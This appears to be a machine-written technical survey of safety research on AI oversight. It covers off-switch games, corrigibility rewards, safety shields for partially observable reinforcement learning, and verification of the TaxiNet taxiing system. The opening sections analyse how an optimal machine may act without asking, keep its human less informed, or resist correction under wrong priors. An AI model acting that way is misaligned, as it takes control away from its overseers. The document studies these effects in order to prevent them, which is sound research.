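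A channel too narrow to carry the whole observation can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the machine has three possible observations, A1, A2 and A3, and the human has four. A3 can be made arbitrarily common. Each payoff in the table below is already multiplied by the probability of the machine's observation, so the expected payoff is the sum of the cells where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

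| Human's observation | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The original has 1 in place of 1.5. With that value, two different plans tie when the machine has two messages, one of which has it always wait. The higher value breaks the tie and gives the result that Garber and colleagues describe:

| Messages available to the machine | Best policy for the machine | Expected payoff |
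|---|---|---|
| One (no information) | Always wait | 7.5 |
| Two | Wait after A1 and A2, act unasked after A3 | 9.875 |
| Three | Always wait | 10.375 |

With two messages, the machine can tell the human whether it has seen A1 or A2, which matters a great deal when she has seen B1 or B2, but it has no message left for A3. Using one message for both A1 and A3 would make her answers worse, so the machine acts after A3 without asking her. If A3 occurs 98% of the time, adding the second message reduces how often the machine waits from 100% to 2% of cases.

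The payoff still cannot fall when the two sides gain a message, because they can always ignore it. But the machine may wait more or less often under the new best plan, because the message lets the two sides run the action in combinations of cases that they could not previously single out. Waiting is also a kind of message. In the File Deletion Game, a human who knows the machine's policy can infer from any request that the code is modern.

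Messages from the human can also have an unexpected effect. In another example, the machine waits in 40% of cases when the human can send it one bit. When the human can't, it waits in only 20% of cases and switches itself off in the rest.

### The assumptions behind the result

Garber and colleagues assume shared goals, optimal play, free human feedback, a single round and a prior that both sides know. Shared goals make their negative result stronger, since a machine with other goals would have further reasons to avoid shutdown. But they also raise the question of why anyone should object to a machine that acts unasked only when this increases the human's payoff. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff function may leave out part of what the human values. If so, the extra ¾ in the File Deletion Game measures only part of what matters to the human, who has given up some control to get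 it.

Garber and colleagues also study a less sophisticated human, who infers nothing from the fact that the machine has asked. In the File Deletion Game she gives the same answers as a sophisticated player would, so the machine still does best to run legacy code without asking. Giving such a human more information can lower the payoff. In one example it falls from ½ to ⅓ when she sees more, so the machine would do better to keep her less informed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human plays optimally.

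The assumption of a shared prior matters more. Suppose the machine assumes that both versions are equally common, while 90% of users actually have version 2.0. It expects to gain 1 on average by running legacy code without asking, but it loses 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, and the human has no chance to stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human with bounded rationality who can send information about her preferences, but it also treats the parameters of the game as common knowledge.

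Wrong assumptions about the human can also invalidate the original guarantee. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Ryan Carey, who found that a machine with a wrong prior about the human's rationality or values can still resist correction. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a machine might not value learning about human preferences, or might not be certain to learn the true ones.

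The theorems describe the best possible policies, which training may not find, so they don't predict how a trained system will behave. Even deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often games like their examples arise in practice. They do prove that shared goals and a rational human don't guarantee deference when the two sides observe different things.

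### Making the request count

Asking carries no penalty in any of these games, but *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds one. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator cannot see this. The grasp is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken, so her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would approve the grasp.

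Suppose the robot finds a broken bracket. Asking the operator reduces the payoff by 100, and if she does not take the question as a warning, she approves the grasp anyway. The robot therefore gains nothing by asking and goes ahead with a grasp it knows is dangerous. If both sides understand that the robot asks only about broken brackets, she knows to stop it when it asks. Asking is then worthwhile if the robot thinks there is at least a 12% chance that this operator would object to the damage.

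The problem here arises when the operator considers a danger unlikely. If she put the probability of a broken bracket above 34%, she would stop the robot even without inferring anything from its question. She can learn from the outcomes over repeated rounds, but a grasp with a broken bracket topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time, so she would probably learn from an accident.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes rewarding the machine directly for waiting. The machine's objective has five weighted parts: deference to the human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The weights are set so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. Nayebi proves that in a single round the machine always waits, whatever each side observes, and presents this as a way to avoid the effects that Garber and colleagues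 found.

To make the machine always wait in the File Deletion Game, the penalty for not waiting would have to exceed 1.5, the average gain from running legacy code unasked. Always waiting would lower the payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the machine could not describe the code. But Nayebi's machine can send messages, and truthfully reporting the code's type would raise the payoff to 2. Nayebi shows that a machine that always waits can still do harm on average. The proof that it benefits the human holds only if she switches it off whenever her information favours doing so.

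Nayebi also states a theorem for many rounds and learned objectives, which bounds the probability that the machine acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The theorem requires three safety margins, computed from the weights, to each exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task reward. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward two steps ahead would then count for less than 1.3% of its value, so the theorem does not cover machines that plan far ahead.

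## Shields computed from what the agent cannot rule out

A shield sits between the agent and its environment and blocks every action it classifies as unsafe, whereas the human in the off-switch games could refuse an action only if the machine asked. Designers usually compute the shield in advance from a model of the environment. When the agent observes the true state, an algorithm finds every state from which some policy can avoid harm forever. At run time, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. As Heck, Macák and colleagues explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), such a shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe.

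An agent that cannot fully observe its state cannot look it up in such a list, but it can track its belief support, the set of states that its history has not ruled out. A shield can then use these sets instead of individual states.

### From possible states to allowed actions

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined shields of this kind with deep reinforcement learning. The method has three steps:

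1. The agent updates its support. After action a and observation o, the new support B′ contains every state that the agent could have reached from the old support B and in which o is possible.
2. Before the agent starts, an algorithm finds the winning region. This is the collection of all supports from which some policy stays safe, whichever state in the support is the true one.
3. At run time, the shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow it leads to a support in the winning region.

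In the notation used for the belief update, the first step is

B′ = {s′ : O(s′, a, o) > 0 and T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B}

For the second step, a simple algorithm starts with all supports that contain no unsafe state. It deletes any support in which every action could lead outside the collection, and repeats this until no such support remains. Carr and colleagues use a faster method based on a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for solutions to large sets of logical constraints.

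In the experiments, a winning policy must also reach a goal with probability 1, so the shield blocks actions that lead to dead ends as well as those that lead to danger. This requirement does not limit how long the agent takes, and the agent is certain to reach a goal only if it keeps trying every allowed action.

The update checks only whether T and O are above zero, so the designer has to know which transitions and observations are possible, such as a robot's wheels slipping, but not how likely they are. If the shield only has to prevent harm, the model can include transitions that never happen, which can only make the shield more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal, the list of transitions has to be exact, because a door that exists only in the model could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

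### The shield at the junction

Suppose that the robot at the junction can turn left, turn right or stop, and that the shield only has to prevent falls.

| Reliability of the sign | Reading | Belief support | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never misread | A | {A} | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Never misread | B | {B} | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read correctly 90% of the time | A or B | {A, B} | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

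If the sign is always right, the support (the set of states the robot cannot rule out) is a single state, and the shield allows the safe turn and blocks the other. The robot never falls, even if it is still learning and picks its actions at random. If the sign is right only 90% of the time, the support contains both states however many readings the robot takes, so the shield allows it only to stop.

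After ten readings of "A" in a row, the probability of sign B is about 1 in 3.5 billion, but B is still in the support. If the robot must also deliver its parcel, the winning region is empty, because stopping does not deliver the parcel.

Guarantees of certainty become overcautious when sensors are noisy, because an error that happens once in a billion readings has the same effect on the support as one that happens every second reading. Support-based shields are useful when some observations completely rule out some states.

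### Experiments with and without a shield

Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six simulated grid environments. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. It observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. In Refuel, a rover receives noisy information about its position and battery level. In Rocks, the agent has to find out which rocks are dangerous to collect. In the other three, the agent sees only part of the grid and must avoid or catch moving robots. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute.

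They trained agents with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms, one of which had a recurrent memory. For REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns from complete episodes, they counted the episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule. The counts below are averages over the six environments, with 5,000 episodes of training:

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
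|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the rule in 63% of training episodes. When Carr and colleagues let the agent observe the true state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six environments, even without a shield. So the hidden state was the main obstacle to learning.

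Shields also helped agents learn to reach their goals. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it found the exit after about 47 steps, which gave it a reward to learn from. The benefit was much smaller in Evade, where the agent must escape from a faster robot. The shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8%. It mostly blocked actions that were very unlikely to lead to a collision, so it made little difference to the trained agent's reward.

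In Refuel, a shield could reduce reward when episodes were very short. An unshielded rover often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded rover kept turning back to recharge and ran out of time.

### The state estimate without the shield

A shield includes a state estimate, and perhaps that estimate is all the agent needs. To test this, Carr and colleagues gave unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input. In a problem like the junction, the support shows which sign the agent saw, so the agent does not have to learn to remember it.

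The extra input sped up learning in some environments, but the agents still broke the safety rule. A support shows where the agent might be, but the agent still has to learn which actions are dangerous there, usually by trying them. In one example from Obstacle, the agent estimated the value of moving south at 784 and of moving west at 733. South was better in most of the states it considered possible, but risked a collision in the others. The agent went south twice and hit an obstacle.

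Carr and colleagues then added the shield's list of allowed actions to the agent's input, without enforcing it. In Obstacle, this agent still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the raw observations, so the shield's advantage came largely from enforcement.

### Removing the shield after training

An operator might want to remove a shield after training because it is too cautious, or to avoid running it on a small robot. Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes and then switched it off. All 1,867 violations must have happened in the remaining 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%, which is only moderately better than the 63% for agents that never had a shield. The shielded agents had learned how to reach the goal, but they had never experienced the consequences of the actions the shield blocked.

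The gradual version applied the shield with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, so the agent could occasionally take a forbidden action and learn from the penalty. Its count of 27 violations during training is low partly because the shield was still active for some of that time. The counts after training, 5 violations instead of 502, are a fairer comparison. But without the shield, the agent's safety is no longer proven, and the low count is evidence only about these six environments.

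### Probabilistic shields for noisy sensors

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested the support-based shield with noisier sensors. In their version of Obstacle, which has 50 states and only three observations, the shield left the agent with no allowed action in 98–99% of runs. The agent failed in the other 1–2%, probably because the shield relied on estimated sensor errors and the simulated sensor could deviate from those estimates. Their version of Refuel had too many supports for them to compute a shield. In a model of a taxiing aircraft, the winning region was empty. The shield worked well only in CartPole, a balancing task in which each observation almost determines the state.

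A probabilistic shield uses the belief instead of the support. It allows an action if the action is safe with probability at least β, a chosen threshold. With β = 0.95, this rule lets the junction robot deliver in most runs after two readings, whereas the support-based shield makes it stop every time.

Designers often have to estimate the sensor model from limited data. Scarbro and Mangal therefore compute a confidence interval for each error rate and allow an action only if it passes the threshold for every rate in the interval. Suppose designers test the robot on 100 images of each sign and it reads 90 of each correctly. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 82.4% to 95.1%. In the worst case, two readings of "A" give a belief of 0.956, so the shield allows a left turn. If they had tested only ten images of each sign and the robot had read nine of each correctly, the interval would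 start at 55.5%, the worst-case belief would be 0.61, and the shield would block the turn.

In Obstacle, the shield with intervals cut failures to 6% of runs, but the agent got stuck in 80% and completed only 14%. With a shield that used a single estimate for each error rate, the agent failed in 16% of runs, got stuck in 52% and completed 32%. These figures are for the threshold that gave each shield the fewest failures. With so few runs completed, either shield would be of little use in practice. The interval method was also at least a hundred times slower, and impractical in two of the four environments.

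Its guarantee also weakens over time. If every allowed action is safe with probability at least β, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for H steps is β^H. For β = 0.95 and the 25 steps of Obstacle, this is 0.28, although the agent avoided failure in 94% of runs. Guaranteeing 99% safety over 25 steps would require a β of about 0.9996, which would block many more actions.

Heck and colleagues conclude that, even when the agent observes the true state, no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of an accident over a whole run and allow every policy that meets the limit. In their example, the agent ends up in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a risky action that always causes an accident, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the risky action in only one room meets the limit, so a shield that allows every such policy must permit the action in both rooms.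 That shield would also allow a policy that takes the risky action in both rooms and therefore always has an accident.

Their alternative tracks the risks it has already permitted and allows another only if the total stays within the limit. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, an established type of probabilistic shield let a greedy agent reach a bad state with probability 47.9%, the same as with no shield. With the new shield, the probability was 1.0%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves a limit on risk over the whole run. Both methods assume that the agent observes the true state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reports that earlier work on shields for hidden states had considered only safety with probability 1 over an unlimited time.

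### Larger environments

Large models can have too many supports to check, so researchers have tried dividing the models into parts. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, did this for a planner that chooses each action by simulating possible futures. In one environment with 1.2 million states, they could not compute one shield for the whole model within an hour, but they could compute a shield from smaller parts. The shielded planner visited no unsafe states in any environment, while the unshielded planner averaged 192 unsafe visits per run in the largest version of Refuel.

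If the planner applies the shield only to its next real action, its simulated futures still include unsafe moves, which distort its estimates. In a medium-sized version of Refuel, applying the shield to every simulated action as well raised the average return from −262 to 905.

The absence of failures in this experiment is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because Sheng and colleagues ran each method only ten times. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The theorem does not fully guarantee safety either, because the planner represents its belief by a sample of states, which Sheng and colleagues acknowledge can miss an unsafe state. A sample of 10,000 misses a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 37% of the time, and the shield may then allow an action that is fatal in that state.

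In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) shield learning agents by dividing the model into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid, and computing a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just beyond its border, so its shield can block an unsafe exit. The agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

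| Environment | States in the full model | Time for one shield | Time for separate shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Over 100,000 s | 860 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Over 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

The paper reports a gain of two orders of magnitude in environment size, but its state counts show a smaller gain. The largest model for which a single shield was feasible had 10,368 states, about a fifth of the 49,235 in the table. The method also handled a version of Evade whose size is unknown because it was too large for the software to build as a whole.

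Agents with separate shields had no violations, and 95% of their runs succeeded after training, the same as with a single shield. Without a shield, 40% succeeded. The violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they are probably not new measurements.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that the combined shields never let the agent enter an unsafe state, but the proof does not guarantee that the agent always has an allowed action. Suppose a designer splits the junction model by sign, and the robot cannot read the sign and cannot stop once it arrives. The shield for sign A lets the robot approach because it could then turn left, and the shield for sign B lets it approach because it could turn right. At the junction, the two shields have no allowed action in common. A single shield for the whole model would have kept the robot away. Whether an allowed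 action remains can therefore depend on how the model is split, which the researchers chose by hand in these experiments.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends shielding to several agents that each see only part of the environment, giving each agent its own shield. In the experiments, these shields improved safety without reducing task performance.

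### Learning the shield's model

All the shields described above for hidden states need a model of the environment. Two papers from 2026 relax this requirement for agents that observe the true state. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026), the designer knows which transitions are possible, and the agent estimates their probabilities as it explores. The shield may be very cautious at first but becomes less so as the estimates improve.

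*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a case in which even the possible transitions are unknown. The designer must then supply a minimum probability for any transition that can happen, which lets the agent rule out transitions it hasn't seen after enough tries. If the minimum is 0.1%, the agent can rule out an outcome with 95% confidence after about 3,000 tries in which it doesn't occur. The agent needs that many tries for every combination of state and action.

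Neither approach is easy to apply when states are hidden, because the agent cannot count transitions between states it does not observe. It would also have to learn which observations are possible in each state, and a support-based shield is unsafe if the agent misses any of them.

### Zero violations in simulation

Carr and colleagues tested their shields in simulators with the same possible transitions and observations as the shields' models. The theorem already implies zero violations under these conditions, so finding none mainly confirms that the software works. The experiments are more informative about what the theorem doesn't cover, such as how fast agents learn, how much reward they lose and what happens when the shield is removed. They provide no evidence about hazards missing from the models.

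Suppose the shield's model at the junction assumes that the robot never misreads the sign, but the robot actually misreads it in 10% of runs. After a reading of "A", the support is {A} and the shield blocks the right turn. If the sign was really B, the right turn was the safe one. A robot that always makes the permitted turn falls in 10% of runs, and it cannot learn to do better by turning the other way. In a simulator based on the same model, the robot would never fall.

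A second reading would expose many of these errors. Whenever the two readings disagree, the support becomes empty, and the designer can program the robot to stop. The robot then falls only if both readings are wrong, in which case nothing it observes before the turn contradicts the model.

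## Guarantees for an aircraft that estimates its position with a neural network

The shields described so far need a list of possible observations for each state. Nobody can write such a list for a camera, because the same position can produce countless images. Designers therefore often use a perception network, and a safety analysis has to account for its errors. Much of the research on this problem has used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway.

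### The TaxiNet loop

TaxiNet repeats four steps:

1. A camera on the right wing takes a picture of the ground ahead.
2. A neural network with 24 layers estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline.
3. A controller uses the two estimates to choose a steering command.
4. The aircraft moves, which changes its true position and the next picture.

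The network is the state-construction module, and its two estimates are the agent state. They depend only on the latest image, so the system has no memory. An error at one step affects later steps, because a wrong command moves the aircraft to a place where the network may be less accurate. The network's accuracy on a fixed set of images therefore doesn't determine how safe the whole loop is.

Researchers have analysed this loop in four main ways, which differ in what they assume about the network:

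| Method | Assumption about the network | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | None, because the real network processes simulated images | Examples of failure |
| Table of error rates | Errors are as frequent as on a set of test images | Probability of failure over a number of moves |
| Derived requirement | None, because any estimate may be wrong | Sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe |
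| Separate tables for each condition | Errors are as frequent as on test images from the same condition | Probability of failure for a sequence of conditions |

### Failures in a flight simulator

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for violations in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the weather and the aircraft's starting position. Some runs started up to 8 metres from the centreline, so the aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres. It then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

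In over 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When Fremont and colleagues repeated failed runs using the true position instead of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so errors in the estimates had caused the failures.

The aircraft tracked the centreline poorly in dim early-morning light. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where an intersecting runway hid the markings. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated for no obvious reason. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the image during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

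They then retrained the network on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original set:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline at the intersection. Fremont and colleagues also took the network trained on random conditions and trained it further with extra pictures of the intersection, but its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. They concluded that a failure rate of 14% was clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

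### From error rates to failure probabilities

Simulated runs can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are no others. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, computed a probability of failure instead. They divided the aircraft's position into five strips and its heading into three ranges, which gives 15 states. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its errors. For the heading, the error rates were:

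| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table for position shows frequent aliasing. When the aircraft was in the leftmost strip, 4.8 to 8 metres from the centreline, the network placed it in the central strip in 38% of images. The controller then receives the same position estimate as it would on the centreline.

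The two tables replace the camera and the network. Combined with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement, they form a Markov chain, in which the present state determines the probability of each next state. For example, an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight ahead receives an unnecessary steering command in 39% of moves. A program called a model checker can then compute the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

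Working through the published model for 29 moves, starting on the centreline, gives these results:

| Version | Leaves the taxiway | Turns too far | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a run-time check | 21% | 25% | 46% |
| With a run-time check | 14% | 13% | 27% |

The run-time check looks for patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied large errors on earlier images. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops the aircraft if ten images in a row fail. About 82% of the test images passed. On those images, the network was right about the heading 76% of the time and the position 66% of the time, compared with 70% and 62% on all images. These modest gains reduce the probability of failure by about two fifths, because every avoided error also prevents the wrong move that would have followed.

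The calculation assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions stay the same. It also assumes that the error on each image is independent, although a shadow or dim light can cause errors on many images in a row. It treats the run-time check the same way, so if one image fails, the next is still as likely to pass as the first was, although at dusk both would probably fail.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of test images. Computing a single probability over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, but with intervals they could cover only three moves within two hours.

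### Requirements for an arbitrary network

A safety analysis does not have to rely on measured error rates. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) allowed the network to return any estimate at any time. They then used an algorithm that worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe.

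One of the resulting requirements applies when the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and pointing further right. It allows the network to estimate this state correctly, or to estimate that the aircraft is centred and pointing right, or that it is to the right and pointing straight ahead. The last two estimates are wrong but harmless, because the controller turns left in all three cases. Developers can test a network against such requirements, which are less strict than requiring the correct state every time.

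The algorithm also produces a monitor that stops the system as soon as an estimate would lead to an unsafe command. The monitor receives only the estimates, yet it guarantees safety in the model however inaccurate the network is. The model's aircraft starts at a known position and every command has exactly one effect, so the monitor can track the true position from the commands that the estimates produce. With three position strips, the monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach.

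The monitor in effect adds the memory that TaxiNet lacks, but its guarantee depends on the movement model instead of the network. If wind pushed the aircraft sideways, the position calculated from the commands would be wrong.

The monitor also stops the aircraft often. At the published model's error rates, an aircraft that starts centred and straight has an 8% chance of being stopped by the time of its second image. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 over long runs, though more slowly if the network is more accurate.

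### Bright and dark conditions

The error table in the 2023 work combined images taken in different light. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated the images by lighting in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. In the dark, it classified a centred, straight aircraft as pointing left more often (621 images) than it classified one correctly (499 images).

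They built a separate error table for each condition and computed the probability of failure over 40 steps. The figures below are the worst case for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Light during the run | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
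| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The combined table treats the light as if it changed at random from one image to the next. Its result is ten times the true figure for a bright run and just over half the true figure for a dark one. The same kind of averaging gave the junction robot a wrong estimate of the risk of turning left.

The estimated probability of failure also depends on modelling choices. The 2023 model gives 46% over 29 moves, while the combined table gives about 31% over 40 steps. One likely reason is that the earlier model treats errors in position and heading as independent, whereas Watson and colleagues count them together. They advise readers to treat the exact probabilities cautiously because the models are highly simplified.

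If the order of lighting conditions is unknown, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting states from which the aircraft fails within a block of 20 steps with probability at most ε, whatever the light. If the aircraft does not fail, it must also end the block in that set. The probability of failure over k blocks is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For bright light alone, they proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives at most 9.6% over ten blocks. For any mixture of bright and dark, they needed ε = 0.306, which gives a limit of 52% after only two blocks.

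### Sets of possible positions

All of these methods analyse a network that returns a single estimate for each image. A network can instead return a set of states that is likely to include the true one. Conformal prediction does this with a method that works for any network. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), which uses the technique to decide when a pouring robot should switch to a safer controller, describes the general procedure:

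1. Run the network on n calibration images whose true states are known. Give each image a score that is higher when the network's output fits the true state less well, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to that state.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new image, compute the score that each possible state would have, and include every state whose score is no higher than the threshold.

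The resulting set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the images is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls at or below the threshold with at least that probability. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, although the sets are then larger.

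### The conformal shield

William Scarbro, Calum Imrie and colleagues combined these sets with a shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They first compute a shield for an agent that knows its true state s. For each action a, let σ(s, a) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows

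Δ(s) = {a : σ(s, a) ≤ λ}

where λ is the largest risk the designer will accept. When the network returns a set B of possible states, the conformal shield allows an action only if it is in Δ(s) for every s in B.

Suppose an image shows that the aircraft is centred but not whether it is pointing left or right. A left turn could take it past the angle limit if it is pointing left, and a right turn could do the same if it is pointing right. The shield therefore blocks both turns and allows the aircraft only to go straight, provided the risk of going straight is low enough in both states.

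Support-based shields apply the same rule to the belief support, which includes even very unlikely states. A prediction set leaves those out, but it also ignores the history. If one image shows the aircraft near the left edge, the prediction set for the next image can still include the right edge, although the aircraft could not have moved that far. However, designers who use prediction sets do not need a model of how positions produce images.

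### A theorem for perfect perception

For an agent that always knows its true state, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* proves that the shield limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps to

1 − (1 − λ)^n

The proof tracks the probability that the agent is still in a state where the shield allows at least one action. Each allowed action has a risk of at most λ, so each step multiplies this probability by at least 1 − λ. No general bound can be tighter, because an agent whose only action fails with probability λ at every step meets this one exactly.

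With λ = 0.01, the limit over 30 steps is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% over the same period would require a λ of about 0.0003. Computing σ with a longer lookahead does not improve the limit, though it may make a particular system safer.

The theorem assumes that the shield allows an action in the starting state and that the agent never reaches a stuck state, where the shield allows none. Some earlier shields avoided stuck states by comparing each action with the safest one available, so at least one action always remained. But the safest available action may still be very dangerous, and those shields cannot guarantee any limit on the total risk. A fixed λ makes the guarantee possible, but it can leave the agent with no allowed action. In one of the paper's examples, the shield allows a first action that leads to a stuck state with a probability arbitrarily close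 to 1.

Small values of λ are also impractical for the taxiing model used in the paper. Each command has a 10% chance of being replaced by one of the other two, with equal probability, because of wind or a mechanical fault. An aircraft that already points left therefore has at least a 5% chance of turning further left, whatever the controller chooses. With λ = 0.01, every such state would be a stuck state. The strictest value in the experiments was λ = 0.1, for which the theorem's limit over 30 steps is 96%, which would guarantee very little even with perfect perception.

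### Why the guarantee is local when the network makes errors

The theorem no longer applies when the agent has to rely on prediction sets, so Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues aim for a weaker, local guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α, the action the shield currently allows has a risk of at most λ, assuming the agent knows its true state from the next step onwards and acts as safely as possible. A real aircraft would still depend on the same network at the next step, so the guarantee does not limit the risk over a whole run.

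The risk of an error can also accumulate over a run. Even if each set contained the true state with probability 99%, at least one set could exclude it in up to 30% of 30-step runs.

The local guarantee also requires the states that the aircraft visits to resemble those in the calibration data, and switching on the shield changes which states the aircraft visits. This could matter because TaxiNet's accuracy varies widely with position. In its error table, the network identified the correct position strip in 84% of images from the central strip but only 25% of images from the leftmost one. The errors of prediction sets can also be concentrated in some positions. Suppose the sets miss the true state in 15% of images near the edges and 0.26% of images elsewhere. If 5% of the calibration images come from the edges, the average error is 1%, the level allowed by α = 0.01. If the aircraft then spends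 40% of its time near the edges, the error rises to about 6%.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues suggest running the shielded system, collecting new calibration images from the states it visits, and repeating the process. However, each new calibration changes the shield, which can change the visited states again. They leave to future work whether this procedure would establish the local guarantee, and they have not yet proved a guarantee for a whole run.

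### Results of the taxiing case study

The experiments used a small wheeled robot in a simulator instead of an aircraft, and a new network instead of TaxiNet. The researchers collected 5,500 images and divided the robot's position and heading into the same 15 states as in the 2023 analysis. They used 825 of the images (15%) for calibration. The threshold for 99% coverage is the 818th-lowest score, so only seven calibration images score above it, and only three score above the threshold for 99.5% coverage.

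A model checker computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck or completing a run of up to 30 steps. The model used measured frequencies for the prediction sets, so these results also depend on an error table. The researchers tested coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5% with λ set to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and compared the results with those of a shield that relied on a single estimate.

The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure. Higher coverage reduced it further but produced larger sets, whose members more often had no allowed action in common. At 95% coverage, the robot was more likely to complete its run than with the ordinary shield, but at 99% and 99.5% it was less likely to, because it got stuck more often.

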